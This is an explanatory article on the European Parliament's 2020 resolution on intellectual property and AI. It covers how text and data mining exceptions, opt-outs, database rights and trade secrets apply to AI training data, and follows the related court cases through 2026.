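# Training data, text and data mining and trade secrets in Stéphane Séjourné's 2020 European Parliament report on AI and intellectual property

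## What the resolution is and how it was made

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on intellectual property rights and the development of artificial intelligence. Intellectual property rights are legal rights over inventions, creative works, brands, designs and the like. To build an AI system, developers need training data, meaning the texts, images, measurements and other material the system learns from, and other people often hold rights in that material. The system then produces texts, pictures or designs that someone may want to own. The resolution addresses both issues, along with patents on AI inventions, and about half of its 23 paragraphs mention data.

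The resolution began as an own-initiative report, in which the European Parliament states its view of a subject and addresses requests to the Commission, the European Union's executive. A committee drafts the report, and it becomes a resolution if the full Parliament votes for it. The resolution is not law. The Commission proposes nearly all EU legislation, and Parliament and the national governments then amend and pass it. The adopted text, titled *Intellectuele-eigendomsrechten bij de ontwikkeling van technologieën op het gebied van artificiële intelligentie* (2020) in its Dutch edition, is numbered P9_TA(2020)0277.

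Parliament dealt with three own-initiative reports on AI that week. Those on ethics and civil liability were "legislative", meaning that Parliament formally asked the Commission to propose a law, and the ethics report included a draft regulation. The one on intellectual property was non-legislative, as Renew Europe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) noted at the time. This was the weaker form, and the text's most concrete request, in paragraph 5, is for an impact assessment. The difference is easy to exaggerate, since the Council of the European Union's *RESOLUTIONS and DECISIONS adopted by the European Parliament at its plenary part-session* (2020) lists all three among the week's 18 non-legislative acts. Interest groups still lobbied over the text. INTA's *IP Rights and AI* (2020) describes the report as non-binding and announces that it includes provisions the trade mark association had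 sought.

Stéphane Séjourné, a French member of the liberal group Renew Europe, wrote the first version. He had entered Parliament in 2019 after two years as political adviser to the French president. The Legal Affairs Committee made him its rapporteur, the member who writes the draft, negotiates over it with the other groups and presents the result. The report addressed requests to the European Commission, where he has been Executive Vice-President for Prosperity and Industrial Strategy since 2024, according to his official biography there. La Lettre's *Commission vice-president's team helps shape EU trade response to China* (2026) still described him as holding that post in November 2026.

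### From draft to vote

The committee published Séjourné's draft on 24 April 2020 and discussed it on 12 May, according to the law firm CMS's *European Commission must address intellectual property and AI*. barnoldlaw's blog post *AI and IP frameworks in the EU* (2020) reproduces, in English, the draft resolution and the explanatory statement in which Séjourné gave his reasons. The draft had 17 paragraphs, six fewer than the final text.

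Three other committees then gave opinions, which are suggestions that the lead committee may accept or reject. According to the procedure file at Parltrack, a database that tracks Parliament's work, Adam Bielan wrote the opinion for the internal market committee, Andor Deli for transport and Sabine Verheyen for culture. Parltrack's *Activities of Anne-Sophie PELLETIER related to 2020/2015(INI)* dates the first two opinions to 8 and 13 July. Members tabled 312 amendments in all, including more than 140 in the Legal Affairs Committee and 70 to the culture committee's draft opinion.

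Séjourné tabled six amendments to his own draft on 27 May. Parltrack's *Activities of Stéphane SÉJOURNÉ related to 2020/2015(INI)* gives their wording. Four concern patents, and none changes the paragraphs on data. Yet those paragraphs grew more than almost any others. Draft paragraph 13, on the use of copyrighted data by AI, had two clauses. Its successor, paragraph 17, has eleven, on subjects ranging from copyright exceptions to deepfakes, media literacy and public procurement. Much of this growth must have come from other members, through their amendments, the opinions and the negotiations in committee. For example, a member of the culture committee proposed a line saying that AI technologies should be openly available for education and research, and paragraph 12 of the adopted text ends with the same idea.

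The Legal Affairs Committee first approved compromise amendments, which replace several competing amendments with one agreed text. It adopted the whole report on 1 October and tabled it for the plenary the next day as A9-0176/2020. Petitjean, in *European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs adopts draft reports on artificial intelligence*, reported the approval of the compromise amendments and singled out the impact study as Séjourné's main demand.

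On 19 October Parliament held a joint debate on six reports, three about AI and three about the coming Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. The European Parliament's *Intellectual property rights for the development of artificial intelligence technologies* (2020), a summary dated 2 October, mentions a passage in the committee's text on the growing need for biometric recognition, for instance in tracing apps during the pandemic. Patrick Breyer, who followed the file for the Greens, asked the plenary to delete the language on biometric surveillance because it had nothing to do with intellectual property. The adopted text has no such passage.

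In paragraph 17, Parliament gives its opinion that registers of the data that AI systems use could make it easier to trace the use of protected works. Members also refused to widen this clause to cover images and videos with biometric data. Agence Europe's *Parliament supports a mandatory liability regime for high-risk artificial intelligence systems* overstated the clause by reporting this as a refusal to extend an "obligation" to keep registers.

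The final vote, on 20 October, was 612 in favour and 66 against, with 12 abstentions, so almost nine in ten of those taking part supported the resolution. These figures come from the European Parliament's *Intellectual property rights for the development of artificial intelligence technologies* (2020), the English summary of the adopted text. The October summary of the committee report has the same title. The resolution mostly asks the Commission to assess, clarify and consider, which gives members little reason to vote against it.

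### The complaint about the White Paper

In February 2020 the European Commission published a European data strategy and a White Paper on AI, which set out what it might regulate and how. In paragraph 1 of the resolution, the European Parliament takes note of both and expects them to help AI in Europe. But it objects that the Commission has not considered the protection of intellectual property in the development of AI, despite its crucial importance.

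The final text from October is less favourable to the White Paper than the April draft, which barnoldlaw reproduces. In the draft, Séjourné "welcomes" the White Paper and writes that the issue "does not seem to have been addressed". The final text only takes note of the White Paper and states the omission as fact.

The complaint fits the White Paper better than the data strategy, and the Commission had been considering the subject elsewhere. Paragraph 15 of Séjourné's draft records that the Commission was considering legislation on the use of data, and that this work included evaluating the intellectual property framework and possibly revising the Database Directive. Paragraph 19 of the adopted text still welcomes such a revision, and paragraph 20 welcomes the Commission's contribution to a consultation on AI and intellectual property at the World Intellectual Property Organisation (WIPO),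 the United Nations agency for the field.

The European Commission had also been studying the issue. On 25 November, five weeks after the vote, it published *Trends and Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), and a study of that kind must have been under way well before October. But the study covers copyright and patent protection for what people produce with the help of AI in science, journalism and pharmaceutical research. Parliament's complaint had more force regarding the material that goes into the systems.

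### Why data mattered

In recital K, the last of the lettered statements before the numbered paragraphs, the European Parliament explains why that material matters. It observes that AI technologies depend heavily on existing content and large amounts of data. It holds that more open and transparent access to certain non-personal data and databases will be crucial for developing AI in Europe and keeping European firms competitive, especially small companies and start-ups. (Non-personal data are data that do not relate to an identifiable person, such as machine readings.) Parliament also calls for interoperability, meaning that data from one system should work in another, because this limits "lock-in", where a firm cannot leave a supplier without losing its data or paying heavily to move them.

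Séjourné was worried about lock-in, though he did not mention it in the body of his draft resolution. In the last paragraph of the explanatory statement that barnoldlaw reproduces, he lists the problems that follow from the "essential role of data": firms depend on data and can be locked in, some companies hold a dominant position, and too little data circulates. He did not explain the mechanism, but a familiar one is that a company with a lot of data can build better products, which attract more users and generate more data, while a newcomer with equally good engineers lacks the data to train on.

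His remedies were modest, and none would loosen copyright. In the short term, he looked to the Open Data Directive, under which public bodies make their information available for reuse, and to licensing agreements for industrial data. In the medium term, he looked to a Commission proposal on shared European data spaces, particularly for sensitive databases such as those in health care. CMS nevertheless thought data was perhaps the biggest question in the draft in terms of how much the law might change, and it read the passage on firms that exploit data as aimed at the technology giants. It also remarked that the draft raised many questions and answered none definitively, which is a fair description of the adopted text too.

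Séjourné said less on this point in the plenary debate. According to the verbatim record, the European Parliament's *Digiteenuste õigusakt ja siseturu toimimise täiustamine* (2020), he presented his report as a third layer of protection, for innovations, after the reports on ethics and liability. Of the three recommendations he named, two concerned the output of AI systems and the third was a grand data strategy, since an AI system needs large sets of data to develop. He did not mention lock-in or dominant firms, and he spent a good part of his time on online hate speech, after the murder of a French teacher a few days earlier.

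Two weeks later he spoke at more length to members of the French National Assembly, in a hearing published as *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Stéphane Séjourné, député européen* (Assemblée nationale, 2020). He calls data the fuel ("carburant") of European digital sovereignty and makes rules for collecting, processing and using data his first priority. He also complains that big companies close off their markets, which makes it hard to agree on common technical standards. He raises intellectual property separately, as one of three blind spots in European regulation, and there he discusses only works that AI might create.

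In both appearances, Séjourné treated data as a matter of industrial policy and intellectual property as a matter of who owns the results. He did not discuss the copying of protected works to train a system, which involves both subjects, although he had given it a sentence in his explanatory statement. He came closer after the committee vote, when, according to Renew Europe, he said it was essential to facilitate "the protection and circulation of copyrighted content, patents and data". Those aims are in tension, because protection allows owners to refuse access, and frequent refusals would limit circulation.

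### The rights at stake and where the resolution deals with them

Copyright gives the author of an original work control over copying and distributing it. It protects the way ideas are expressed but leaves the ideas themselves free for anyone to use. Parliament recalls this principle for computer programs in recital H. Copyright matters for training because developers usually have to copy works before software can analyse them, even if no person ever reads the copies. Séjourné's explanatory statement gives the example of the "Next Rembrandt", a painting that AI generated from 346 digitised works by the painter. Rembrandt died in 1669, so his copyright was no obstacle, but using a living painter's work in the same way would have raised a copyright question.

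A copyright exception permits certain uses of a work without the rights holder's permission. The exceptions most relevant here cover text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital text and data to find patterns, trends and correlations. The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive permits such mining on certain conditions.

Two further forms of protection can apply where copyright does not. The database right lets a database maker who has invested substantially in the contents stop others from taking substantial parts of them, even if they are bare facts. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable care to guard. One body of training data can involve all three forms of protection. A newspaper's archive may contain copyrighted articles and also be protected by the database right as a collection, while an AI company that licenses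 the archive may keep its own cleaned and labelled version as a trade secret.

The main provisions on data are scattered, and several share a paragraph with other subjects. Paragraphs 17 and 18 contain most of the substance.

| Paragraph | What Parliament says there about data |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Mostly the complaint about the White Paper, but also a call for a common European data space |
| 9 | Assess the effects of AI on intellectual property by sector and by type of right, with attention to the role and origin of the data and copyrighted material |
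| 10 | Examine how existing law applies, including the protection of databases and trade secrets |
| 12 | Take account of the legal difficulties of reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works); find ways to test products without exposing trade secrets |
| 15 | Mostly on ownership of AI output, but with a condition about consent for any copyrighted material used, and a call for easier access to data |
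| 17 | Judge the use of protected works under the existing copyright exceptions; encourage voluntary sharing of non-personal data on fair contracts; make as much non-personal data as possible available for training, within EU law |
| 18 | Balance the flow of data against intellectual property and trade secrets; examine whether intellectual property rules are a suitable way to protect data |
| 19 | Welcome a possible revision of the Database Directive and a possible clarification of how the trade secrets directive applies |
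| 20 | Pursue balanced protection in international talks, and support cross-border research and text and data mining |
| 22 | Bring vehicle makers, AI innovators, tourism services and others together to agree on the terms on which they would share their data |

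## Text and data mining: when works may be copied to train AI

Training AI usually involves copying works in several steps. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), developers copy the material into a data set, format it, and process it during training and testing. In the United States, they justify unlicensed copying as fair use, a flexible defence that two lower courts had accepted for AI training by July 2025. EU law instead has a list of specific exceptions, and those for text and data mining in the 2019 Copyright Directive fit training best.

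### The two exceptions

Article 2(2) of the directive defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data to generate information, including but not limited to patterns, trends and correlations. A program that counts how often newspapers mention drought clearly fits this definition. Training a language model is a harder case. Software repeatedly predicts the next word of a text and adjusts the model's numerical settings to reduce its errors, so the settings come to reflect patterns in the language. This looks like analysis, but most developers want the model to write new text, and lawyers disagree about whether copying for that purpose is still mining.

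Article 3 allows research organisations, such as universities, and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, to copy works for mining in scientific research. They must have lawful access to the works, for instance through a subscription or because the works are free to read online. Rights holders cannot opt out, and a contract term that forbids this mining is unenforceable. Both kinds of institution may keep their copies, stored securely, for research purposes such as checking results.

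Article 4 covers everyone, including companies, and mining for any purpose. The works must again be lawfully accessible, and the user may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires. Unlike Article 3, Article 4 does not apply if rights holders have expressly reserved their rights. For works on the public web, the directive gives "machine-readable means" as an example of an appropriate way to reserve them. The most common tool is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated programs should not access. Article 4 also extends to computer programs, which Article 3 does not, so a university that mines software code must respect a reservation too.

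Suppose a newspaper puts its archive online, free to read, and reserves its rights with a robots.txt file that bars AI crawlers (programs that collect web pages). A university copies the archive to train a model for research on how reporting about migration has changed. Because it has lawful access and a scientific purpose, Article 3 allows the copying despite the reservation. A start-up copies the same articles to train a commercial chatbot. It also has lawful access, but Article 4 doesn't apply because of the reservation, so it needs a licence. If the newspaper hadn't reserved its rights, the start-up could have copied the archive without permission or payment.

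If the archive were behind a paywall, the university and the start-up would both need a subscription. The university could then mine the articles even if its contract prohibited mining. If the university passed its data set to the start-up, the start-up would still have to rely on Article 4, because it would be making its own copies for a commercial purpose.

Member states had until June 2021 to write these exceptions into national law. When Parliament voted on the resolution in October 2020, it had almost no practice or case law to go on.

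### What Parliament said about the exceptions

In paragraph 17, the European Parliament says that the use of protected works by AI must be assessed under the existing exceptions to copyright, and it gives the text and data mining exception as an example. It does not say that training falls within that exception, and it does not mention lawful access or the reservation of rights. Rights holders could read the paragraph as a reminder that training needs a legal basis, while developers could take it to mean that one already exists. Parliament did not ask for a new exception or for the existing one to be narrowed.

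The clause is also limited to the use of non-personal data. This limit suits copyright works poorly, because some of them, such as portrait photographs and biographies, are full of personal data. Parliament did not explain how copyright and data protection rules should combine.

Séjourné's draft paragraph 13 was equally noncommittal. His explanatory statement, which barnoldlaw reproduces, was much clearer. It said that data from works may be used to train AI systems that then generate "secondary creations, including for commercial purposes", unless rights holders have expressly reserved the right to such use. This applied Article 4 to generative AI two and a half years before ChatGPT was released. Séjourné left out the condition of lawful access, and he raised training only as an analogy for his main point, that whoever lawfully prepares and publishes an AI-generated work might own the copyright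 in it unless the technology's designer had objected. Parliament does not vote on explanatory statements, so his view that commercial training is allowed never became Parliament's position.

Other members changed the wording of paragraph 13, as the amendments on Parltrack show. The draft referred to "copyrighted data" and only to the mining exceptions. Amendment 124 in the Legal Affairs Committee replaced "copyrighted data" with a longer phrase covering works, other subject matter, data sets and metadata. Amendment 28 in the transport committee added all uses covered by other exceptions. The adopted paragraph reflects both changes. The second could matter in practice, since a developer might also try to rely on another exception, such as the one for temporary copies. Amendment 125 would have limited the sentence to the "lawful use" of copyrighted data. The adopted paragraph leaves out this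 limit, which would have been circular because the assessment is supposed to establish whether the use is lawful.

Parliament adopted neither of two more ambitious amendments from the culture committee, which described the law most plainly. Amendment 42 called text and data mining "key in any AI-related processes" and stressed that developers must access works lawfully and that rights holders have a guaranteed right to opt out in advance. It was evidently meant to protect rights holders, but its wording accepts that the mining rules govern AI training, which many rights holders later disputed. It also overstated the opt-out, which has no effect on research under Article 3. Amendment 56 would have stated that research mining is free and that other mining is allowed on further conditions.

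### The argument from bias

Some members argued for easier mining, saying it would make AI systems fairer. According to amendment 52 in the culture committee, the most efficient way to reduce bias is to make as much data as possible available for training, which requires removing unnecessary barriers to mining. Amendment 133 in the Legal Affairs Committee repeated this for non-personal data and added that developers often choose works that are in the public domain (no longer under copyright) or freely licensed, because these are easy to obtain and carry little risk of a lawsuit. According to the amendment, this skews the selection of training data, which can lead to more harmful bias in the results. It therefore called for more flexibility in using protected material.

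In paragraph 17, Parliament keeps the premise that making as much non-personal data as possible available for training is one of the most efficient ways to limit bias, but only as far as EU law allows. The paragraph drops the demand and does not mention barriers to mining. It also asks the Commission to consider the use of public domain data for this purpose, although amendment 133 had identified reliance on such data as a source of bias.

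The amendment had the better argument here. Copyright in the EU normally lasts until 70 years after the author's death, so a collection of public domain books mostly contains the language and attitudes of people born in the nineteenth century or earlier. Adding government data and recent works released by their authors would help, but would still leave out most modern journalism and fiction. Both amendments overstated the value of volume, though, because a very large collection can underrepresent a language or group, and adding more of the same material would not correct this.

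### Mining across borders

The resolution's other reference to mining is in paragraph 20. Parliament recalls that the EU has an ethical duty to help other parts of the world develop, and wants it to make international cooperation on AI easier, including through copyright exceptions for cross-border research and mining. The paragraph follows amendment 66 in the culture committee almost word for word until the end, where the amendment urged faster international action at the World Intellectual Property Organisation. Parliament instead refers to the exceptions as provided for in the 2019 directive.

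That weakens the sentence considerably. The directive requires all member states to have mining exceptions, which helps a project with partners in countries such as France and Poland, but it cannot authorise copying in Kenya or Brazil. Even within the EU, the directive has no rule for cross-border mining like its rule for cross-border online teaching, under which only the law of the school's own country applies.

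### Whether training counts as mining

The AI Act of 2024 was the first major test of paragraph 17. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind chatbots, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations made under Article 4 of the 2019 directive. This duty has applied since August 2025.

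The duty to respect opt-outs would make little sense if Article 4 never covered training, since developers would then need permission for every protected work, whether or not its owner had opted out. This is probably the best argument from the legislation for Séjourné's 2020 reading, although the lawmakers did not write that training is text and data mining.

The Hamburg Regional Court used a similar argument in September 2024. The photographer Robert Kneschke had sued LAION, a German non-profit that published a data set of nearly six billion image links with descriptions. LAION had downloaded one of his photographs from a stock agency's website to check whether the description matched the picture. The court dismissed the claim under the German version of Article 3, reasoning that creating a data set can be a step in scientific research, that LAION offered the set free of charge, and that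 later use by companies did not change this. The higher court in Hamburg upheld the result in December 2025 and found that the German version of Article 4 also covered the copying. Both rulings concern the preparation of a data set, so they leave open whether the exceptions also cover the training that follows.

Nicola Lucchi, a legal scholar, took the opposite view in a July 2025 study for Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. He argued that generative training goes beyond what the exceptions allow, because lawmakers designed them for extracting information from works, while training absorbs the works' expression and leads to output that can compete with them. He called for harmonised opt-outs, more transparency and fair payment for authors. Parliament returned to these issues in a March 2026 resolution.

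His account of what lawmakers had in mind in 2019 is plausible, since few of them can have been thinking of chatbots. But the definition in Article 2(2) is open-ended, and the same institutions linked Article 4 to AI models in 2024, when they knew what these models could do.

GEMA, which manages songwriters' rights in Germany, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court accepted that the mining exception can cover copying works into a training set. But it found that the model itself contained the lyrics, in the sense that someone could retrieve them from it, and treated this as a further copy. The exception did not cover that copy because it does not serve analysis. OpenAI could appeal. If higher courts follow this reasoning, a developer could comply with Article 4 while collecting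 data and still infringe copyright because its model has memorised some of that data.

### The Advocate General's opinion

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, received its first case on generative AI from a court in Budapest. Like Company, which runs Hungarian web portals, claims that Google used its articles to train the Gemini models and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that the company relies on press publishers' separate right over the online use of their publications, rather than claiming copyright in the articles. Its main example is a Gemini summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton.

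An Advocate General proposes a solution to the Court before the judges decide. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, delivered on 3 November, Maciej Szpunar (2026) advises the Court not to answer the two questions about training. He regards them as hypothetical because he finds nothing to suggest that Google trained Gemini on these articles and does not consider training an "online use" of a press publication.

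He answers them anyway for completeness. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he thinks the mining exception as a rule permits the free use of protected works to train language models. He accepts that training involves copying, then examines the wording, context and purpose of the exception. He also applies the "three-step test", an international rule that limits exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the rights holder, and concludes that it does not call for a different interpretation.

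The second step of the test is the most contestable, because some publishers now sell training licences. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, points out that Szpunar recognises this market and accepts that free training would reduce licensing revenue. Szpunar also says that individual licences would involve considerable transaction costs. Schrepel counts 34 claims about the market in the opinion, 18 of them unsourced, though he adds that this does not make them wrong. The opt-out partly addresses the loss of licensing revenue, since a publisher that reserves its rights can still sell licences, but it does little for an individual author who has never heard of Article 4.

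Szpunar attaches the two conditions of Article 4 to his general rule. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, explains that developers may not collect works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or circumvent technical protection, and that they must respect rightholders' reservations. This is close to what Séjourné wrote in April 2020, but it restores the condition of lawful access. The opinion does not bind the Court, and Szpunar warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

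### What counts as an opt-out

If the exception covers commercial training, it matters a great deal how rights holders can refuse. The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives some detail on this. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. In the copyright chapter, they commit to following robots.txt and other widely adopted machine-readable signals, not bypassing paywalls, and keeping their crawlers away from websites that courts or authorities have identified as persistent infringers.

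It is less clear whether a sentence in a website's terms of use is enough. The stock agency in the LAION case had prohibited automated programs in ordinary English. The first court leaned towards accepting this as machine-readable, since software can now interpret plain language. The appeal judges found that it was not machine-readable with the technology available in 2021, when LAION made its copy. Szpunar accepts robots.txt, and according to Cornelißen he would also accept terms of use if current crawlers can reliably understand them. Under this approach, a sentence that was ineffective in 2021 could become effective by 2026, and its author could not easily tell when that happened.

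Robots.txt has a different weakness, which is that it applies to a website rather than to a copyrighted work. A songwriter cannot use it to protect lyrics that fans have posted on other sites. Schrepel quotes Szpunar's remark that blocking the bots that collect pages for chatbots may also affect how a site appears in search engines, and that Google uses the same bots for both. This is mainly a problem when a chatbot retrieves articles to answer a question. For training, Google offers a separate setting, Google-Extended, which does not affect a site's place in search, and Szpunar recognises it as a valid opt-out.

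In May 2020, amendment 134 in the Legal Affairs Committee asked the Commission for guidance on how to make reservations publicly available in a centralised way when rights holders do not express them in machine-readable form. Parliament left it out. In December 2025 the Commission began consulting on which machine-readable signals AI companies should recognise, and in November 2026 Cornelißen reported that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intended to honour a common robots.txt signal against training. But Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences, complains in *Key Issues* (2026), a list of points dated 19 October, that there is no agreed standard and that tools such as robots.txt are not respected. It proposes an EU registry of opt-outs, an idea close to amendment 134.

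### The judgment and the review

The Court had begun deliberating in November 2026 but had not set a date for judgment. It often follows its Advocates General. If it did so here, it would decline to answer the questions on training, which would then have to wait for another case. Some academics would welcome caution. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards an economy of licences in which non-European multinationals supply AI as a service. It doubts that such an economy would settle whether creators consent or how they share in the revenue.

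The Commission could propose changes sooner. The 2019 directive provides for a review no earlier than June 2026, and in October the Commission was holding a targeted consultation on copyright. In its list of points for that consultation, Creative Commons asks for a clearer and broader Article 3, including a right for researchers to share the data sets they have mined so that others can reproduce their results. It also asks for a mandatory EU-wide research exception that would allow cross-border collaboration and partnerships with companies.

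## Databases and trade secrets: when data may be kept from others

The text and data mining exceptions help only those who already have access to the material. Novels and news articles are usually on sale or online, but much of the data that industrial AI needs is stored on companies' own servers, and copyright often does not cover it.

Suppose sensors in a wind farm's turbines record wind speed, power output, vibration and gearbox temperature every few minutes. After some years, the farm's operator has hundreds of millions of readings, plus notes on which parts failed and when. An AI firm wants all of this data to train a model that predicts gearbox failures, but the operator refuses to share it.

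The operator can refuse to share the data without any intellectual property right, by keeping the files behind a password. Rights start to matter once somebody else has a copy, for instance because a maintenance contractor passed the data on. Copyright doesn't protect individual temperature readings, because they are facts. It can protect a database as a whole, but only if the selection or arrangement of the contents is creative, and sorting readings by turbine and time isn't. The operator would therefore have to rely on the database right or trade secret law.

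### The database right

The EU's Database Directive of 1996 defines a database as a collection of independent works, data or other materials, arranged systematically and individually accessible. To get the database right, the maker must have invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. The right bars others from taking a part that is substantial in size or importance, and systematically taking many small parts can also infringe it. The right lasts 15 years, but a substantial new investment can start another term, so a database that its maker keeps updating may never lose protection.

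In 2004 the Court of Justice held that investment in "obtaining" data covers seeking out and collecting existing material, but not creating it. The British Horseracing Board, which organised the sport's calendar, spent about £4 million a year on a database of races, horses and jockeys. It had sued the bookmaker William Hill for using its lists of runners online. Because the Board drew up the list for each race itself, the cost of doing so could not entitle it to the right.

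The turbine readings could fall on either side of this line. The sensors arguably collect existing information, since the gearbox has a temperature whether or not anyone measures it, but they also arguably create data, since no reading exists until a sensor produces one. In 2010 Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated a motorway toll operator's records of lorry journeys as collected rather than created. The EU's Court of Justice had not settled the matter for machine data when Parliament voted in 2020. Even if the readings are treated as collected, the turbine operator would have to show a substantial investment in the readings themselves, and sensors that came with the turbine as standard might not count for much.

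The Court of Justice limited the right further in 2021, in a dispute between a Latvian job site and a search engine that indexed its advertisements. It held that copying infringes only if it threatens the database maker's chance of recovering its investment. A model that predicts gearbox failures hardly threatens that chance for a company that earns its money from electricity, unless the company also sells its data.

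### Trade secrets

The Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 defines a trade secret as information that meets three conditions. It must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot easily get it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The operator's collection could well qualify as a trade secret. Its competitors do not know how often its turbines stand still, and this information would help them bid against it and help an insurer set a higher premium. The operator would also need to have restricted access to the data and bound its contractors to confidentiality. A single wind-speed reading that anyone nearby could have taken is unlikely to qualify, but the directive also protects combinations of items that are not individually secret.

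Trade secret law forbids dishonest ways of getting, using or disclosing secret information, such as breaking into a server or breaching a confidentiality agreement. It does not give the holder an exclusive right to the information, so anyone may discover it independently. Reverse engineering is also lawful, so a competitor that buys a turbine may take it apart and test it, unless a valid contract forbids this.

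These freedoms matter much more for designs than for data. An engineer can work out how a gearbox functions by examining one, but can learn how hot a particular gearbox ran in March 2019 only from someone who holds the record. This is a reason to treat secret training data differently from secret technology, but the resolution does not distinguish between them.

A text and data mining exception would not give the AI firm access to the operator's readings. Articles 3 and 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive limit both copyright and the database right, but they require lawful access and do not limit trade secret protection. An exception prevents an owner from objecting to certain copying, but does not require the owner to hand over data. If the operator put its readings on a public website without reserving its rights, the firm could mine them under Article 4. The readings would then no longer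 be secret, which is one reason the operator is unlikely to publish them.

### Whether data should be property

In paragraph 10 of the resolution, the European Parliament proposes assessing how the protection of databases and trade secrets applies to AI. In paragraph 18, it calls for the European data strategy to balance the flow, wider use and sharing of data against the protection of intellectual property and trade secrets, while respecting privacy. Paragraph 18 closely follows the wording of amendment 128 in the Legal Affairs Committee and does not specify whether sharing or protection should take priority when they conflict.

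The next clause of paragraph 18 changed more before adoption. Séjourné's draft called for an assessment of whether EU intellectual property rules "are capable of protecting the data needed for the development of AI", which assumed that such data should be protected. Parltrack's *Activities of Patrick BREYER related to 2020/2015(INI)* shows that Breyer wanted Parliament to call instead for intellectual property rules that do not hinder access to data. The Italian social democrat Brando Benifei wanted an assessment of whether the rules risk creating unnecessary barriers, according to Parltrack's *10 Amendments of Brando BENIFEI related to 2020/2015(INI)*. By contrast, Amendment 127 called for further analysis "to legally establish the intellectual property of sectoral data".

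Parliament settled on examining whether intellectual property rules are suitable for protecting data, including the sectoral data needed for AI. This question is better than the draft's because it allows for the possibility that they are unsuitable.

In 2017 the Commission suggested a "data producer's right", which would have given the owner or long-term user of a machine a property right in the non-personal data it generates. Many academics opposed the idea, and the Commission did not pursue it. Breyer's amendment 101 would have had Parliament reject "the concept of data ownership". The adopted text neither rejects nor endorses the concept.

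Supporters of such a right can point out that a contract binds only the people who sign it. If the operator licenses its readings to one firm and they leak to another, it may have no contract to enforce against the second firm, and fear of this might stop it from sharing at all. But trade secret law already covers many leaks, including those where the recipient should have known that the data came from a breach. The operator also doesn't need a reward for collecting the readings, because it needs them to maintain its turbines. On balance, Breyer's position seems right for machine data, where a new property right would mostly add another permission to obtain.

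Paragraph 18 also contains a puzzling reminder that structured data protected by intellectual property, such as databases, do not generally count as data. This seems to come from the culture committee's amendment 50, which applied the point to databases, copyright works and other protected creations. Rights holders had reason to want this, since a policy for the free flow of "data" could otherwise cover a publisher's archive. But declaring that protected material is not data is a weak safeguard. The EU's Data Act of 2023 defines data to include compilations of facts and information, and it protects copyright through a separate provision that leaves copyright law unaffected.

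The paragraph's last two points are less contested. Parliament wants businesses to be fully informed about the use of protected data, especially in their dealings with online platforms, and welcomes the plan for a single European data space.

Parltrack lists separate plenary votes on paragraph 9 and on two parts of paragraph 18, using the numbering of the committee's report. The plenary removed the committee's passage on biometric recognition. If that passage was paragraph 9, every later paragraph moved up by one, and the committee's paragraph 18 is now paragraph 17, which includes the clause on registers of data. Most likely, then, members passed the first part and rejected the second, the extension to biometric data, and neither vote was about databases or trade secrets.

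### Repeal or revision

Some members wanted to abolish the database right. Amendment 63 in the culture committee and Breyer's amendment 85 in the Legal Affairs Committee encouraged the Commission to repeal the Database Directive. Both cited the Commission's first evaluation, from December 2005, as showing that the right had reduced the production of European databases. Amendment 63 added that repeal would fit the Commission's "one in, one out" principle of offsetting the burden of new rules by removing old ones.

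The evaluation is less damning than the amendments suggest. It found that the number of European databases listed in an industry directory rose from 3,092 in 1998 to 4,085 in 2001, then fell to 3,095 in 2004, after the dot-com crash. The Commission concluded that the right's effect on database production was unproven. That is still an embarrassing result for a right that lawmakers created to stimulate investment, and a second evaluation in 2018 again found no evidence that it had done so.

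The case for abolishing the database right was therefore respectable, but the amendments called for repealing the whole directive, which also contains the common rule on when copyright protects a database. That rule requires creativity in selecting or arranging the contents. Without it, some countries might have returned to protecting databases for the labour that went into them. Repealing only the database right would have avoided that risk.

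In paragraph 19, Parliament welcomes a possible revision of the Database Directive and a possible clarification of how the Trade Secrets Directive applies as a general framework. The draft had only noted that the Commission was considering these steps. The word "welcomes" appears in Benifei's amendment 136, and the paragraph's limitation to non-personal data matches Breyer's amendment 138. Parliament does not say whether the revision should strengthen or weaken protection.

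Parliament adopted neither part of Amendment 135, which was more specific. The amendment praised the potential of existing copyright, trade secret and database protection for data, but proposed that regulation focus on making data easier to access and share.

### Reverse engineering and inspection

A company may also want to keep its AI system, including the data inside it, secret from competitors, researchers and the authorities. Paragraph 12 briefly addresses all three cases.

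The draft described reverse engineering as an exception to trade secret protection that might cause problems for intellectual property in AI. Benifei proposed deleting the remark. Breyer's rewrite presents reverse engineering as an exception to both trade secrecy and copyright in computer programs, and ends with the words "that are of core importance for innovation and for research". This phrase could refer to the exceptions or the protections, but given his other amendments, he probably meant the exceptions. The adopted text instead describes the protections as crucial and calls for developers' interests in them to be taken into account. It also keeps a reference to the legal challenges of reverse engineering.

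Parliament then asks the Commission how products can be properly tested, for example in a modular way, without putting rights holders or trade secrets at risk through extensive disclosure of easily copied products. An inspector might test the part of a system that rejects loan applications without receiving the whole system. An amendment reproduced by Parltrack shows that the idea comes from the internal market committee's draft opinion. The amendment would have replaced that idea with assessment at every stage of a product's life and a complaints mechanism, and dropped the concern for rights holders.

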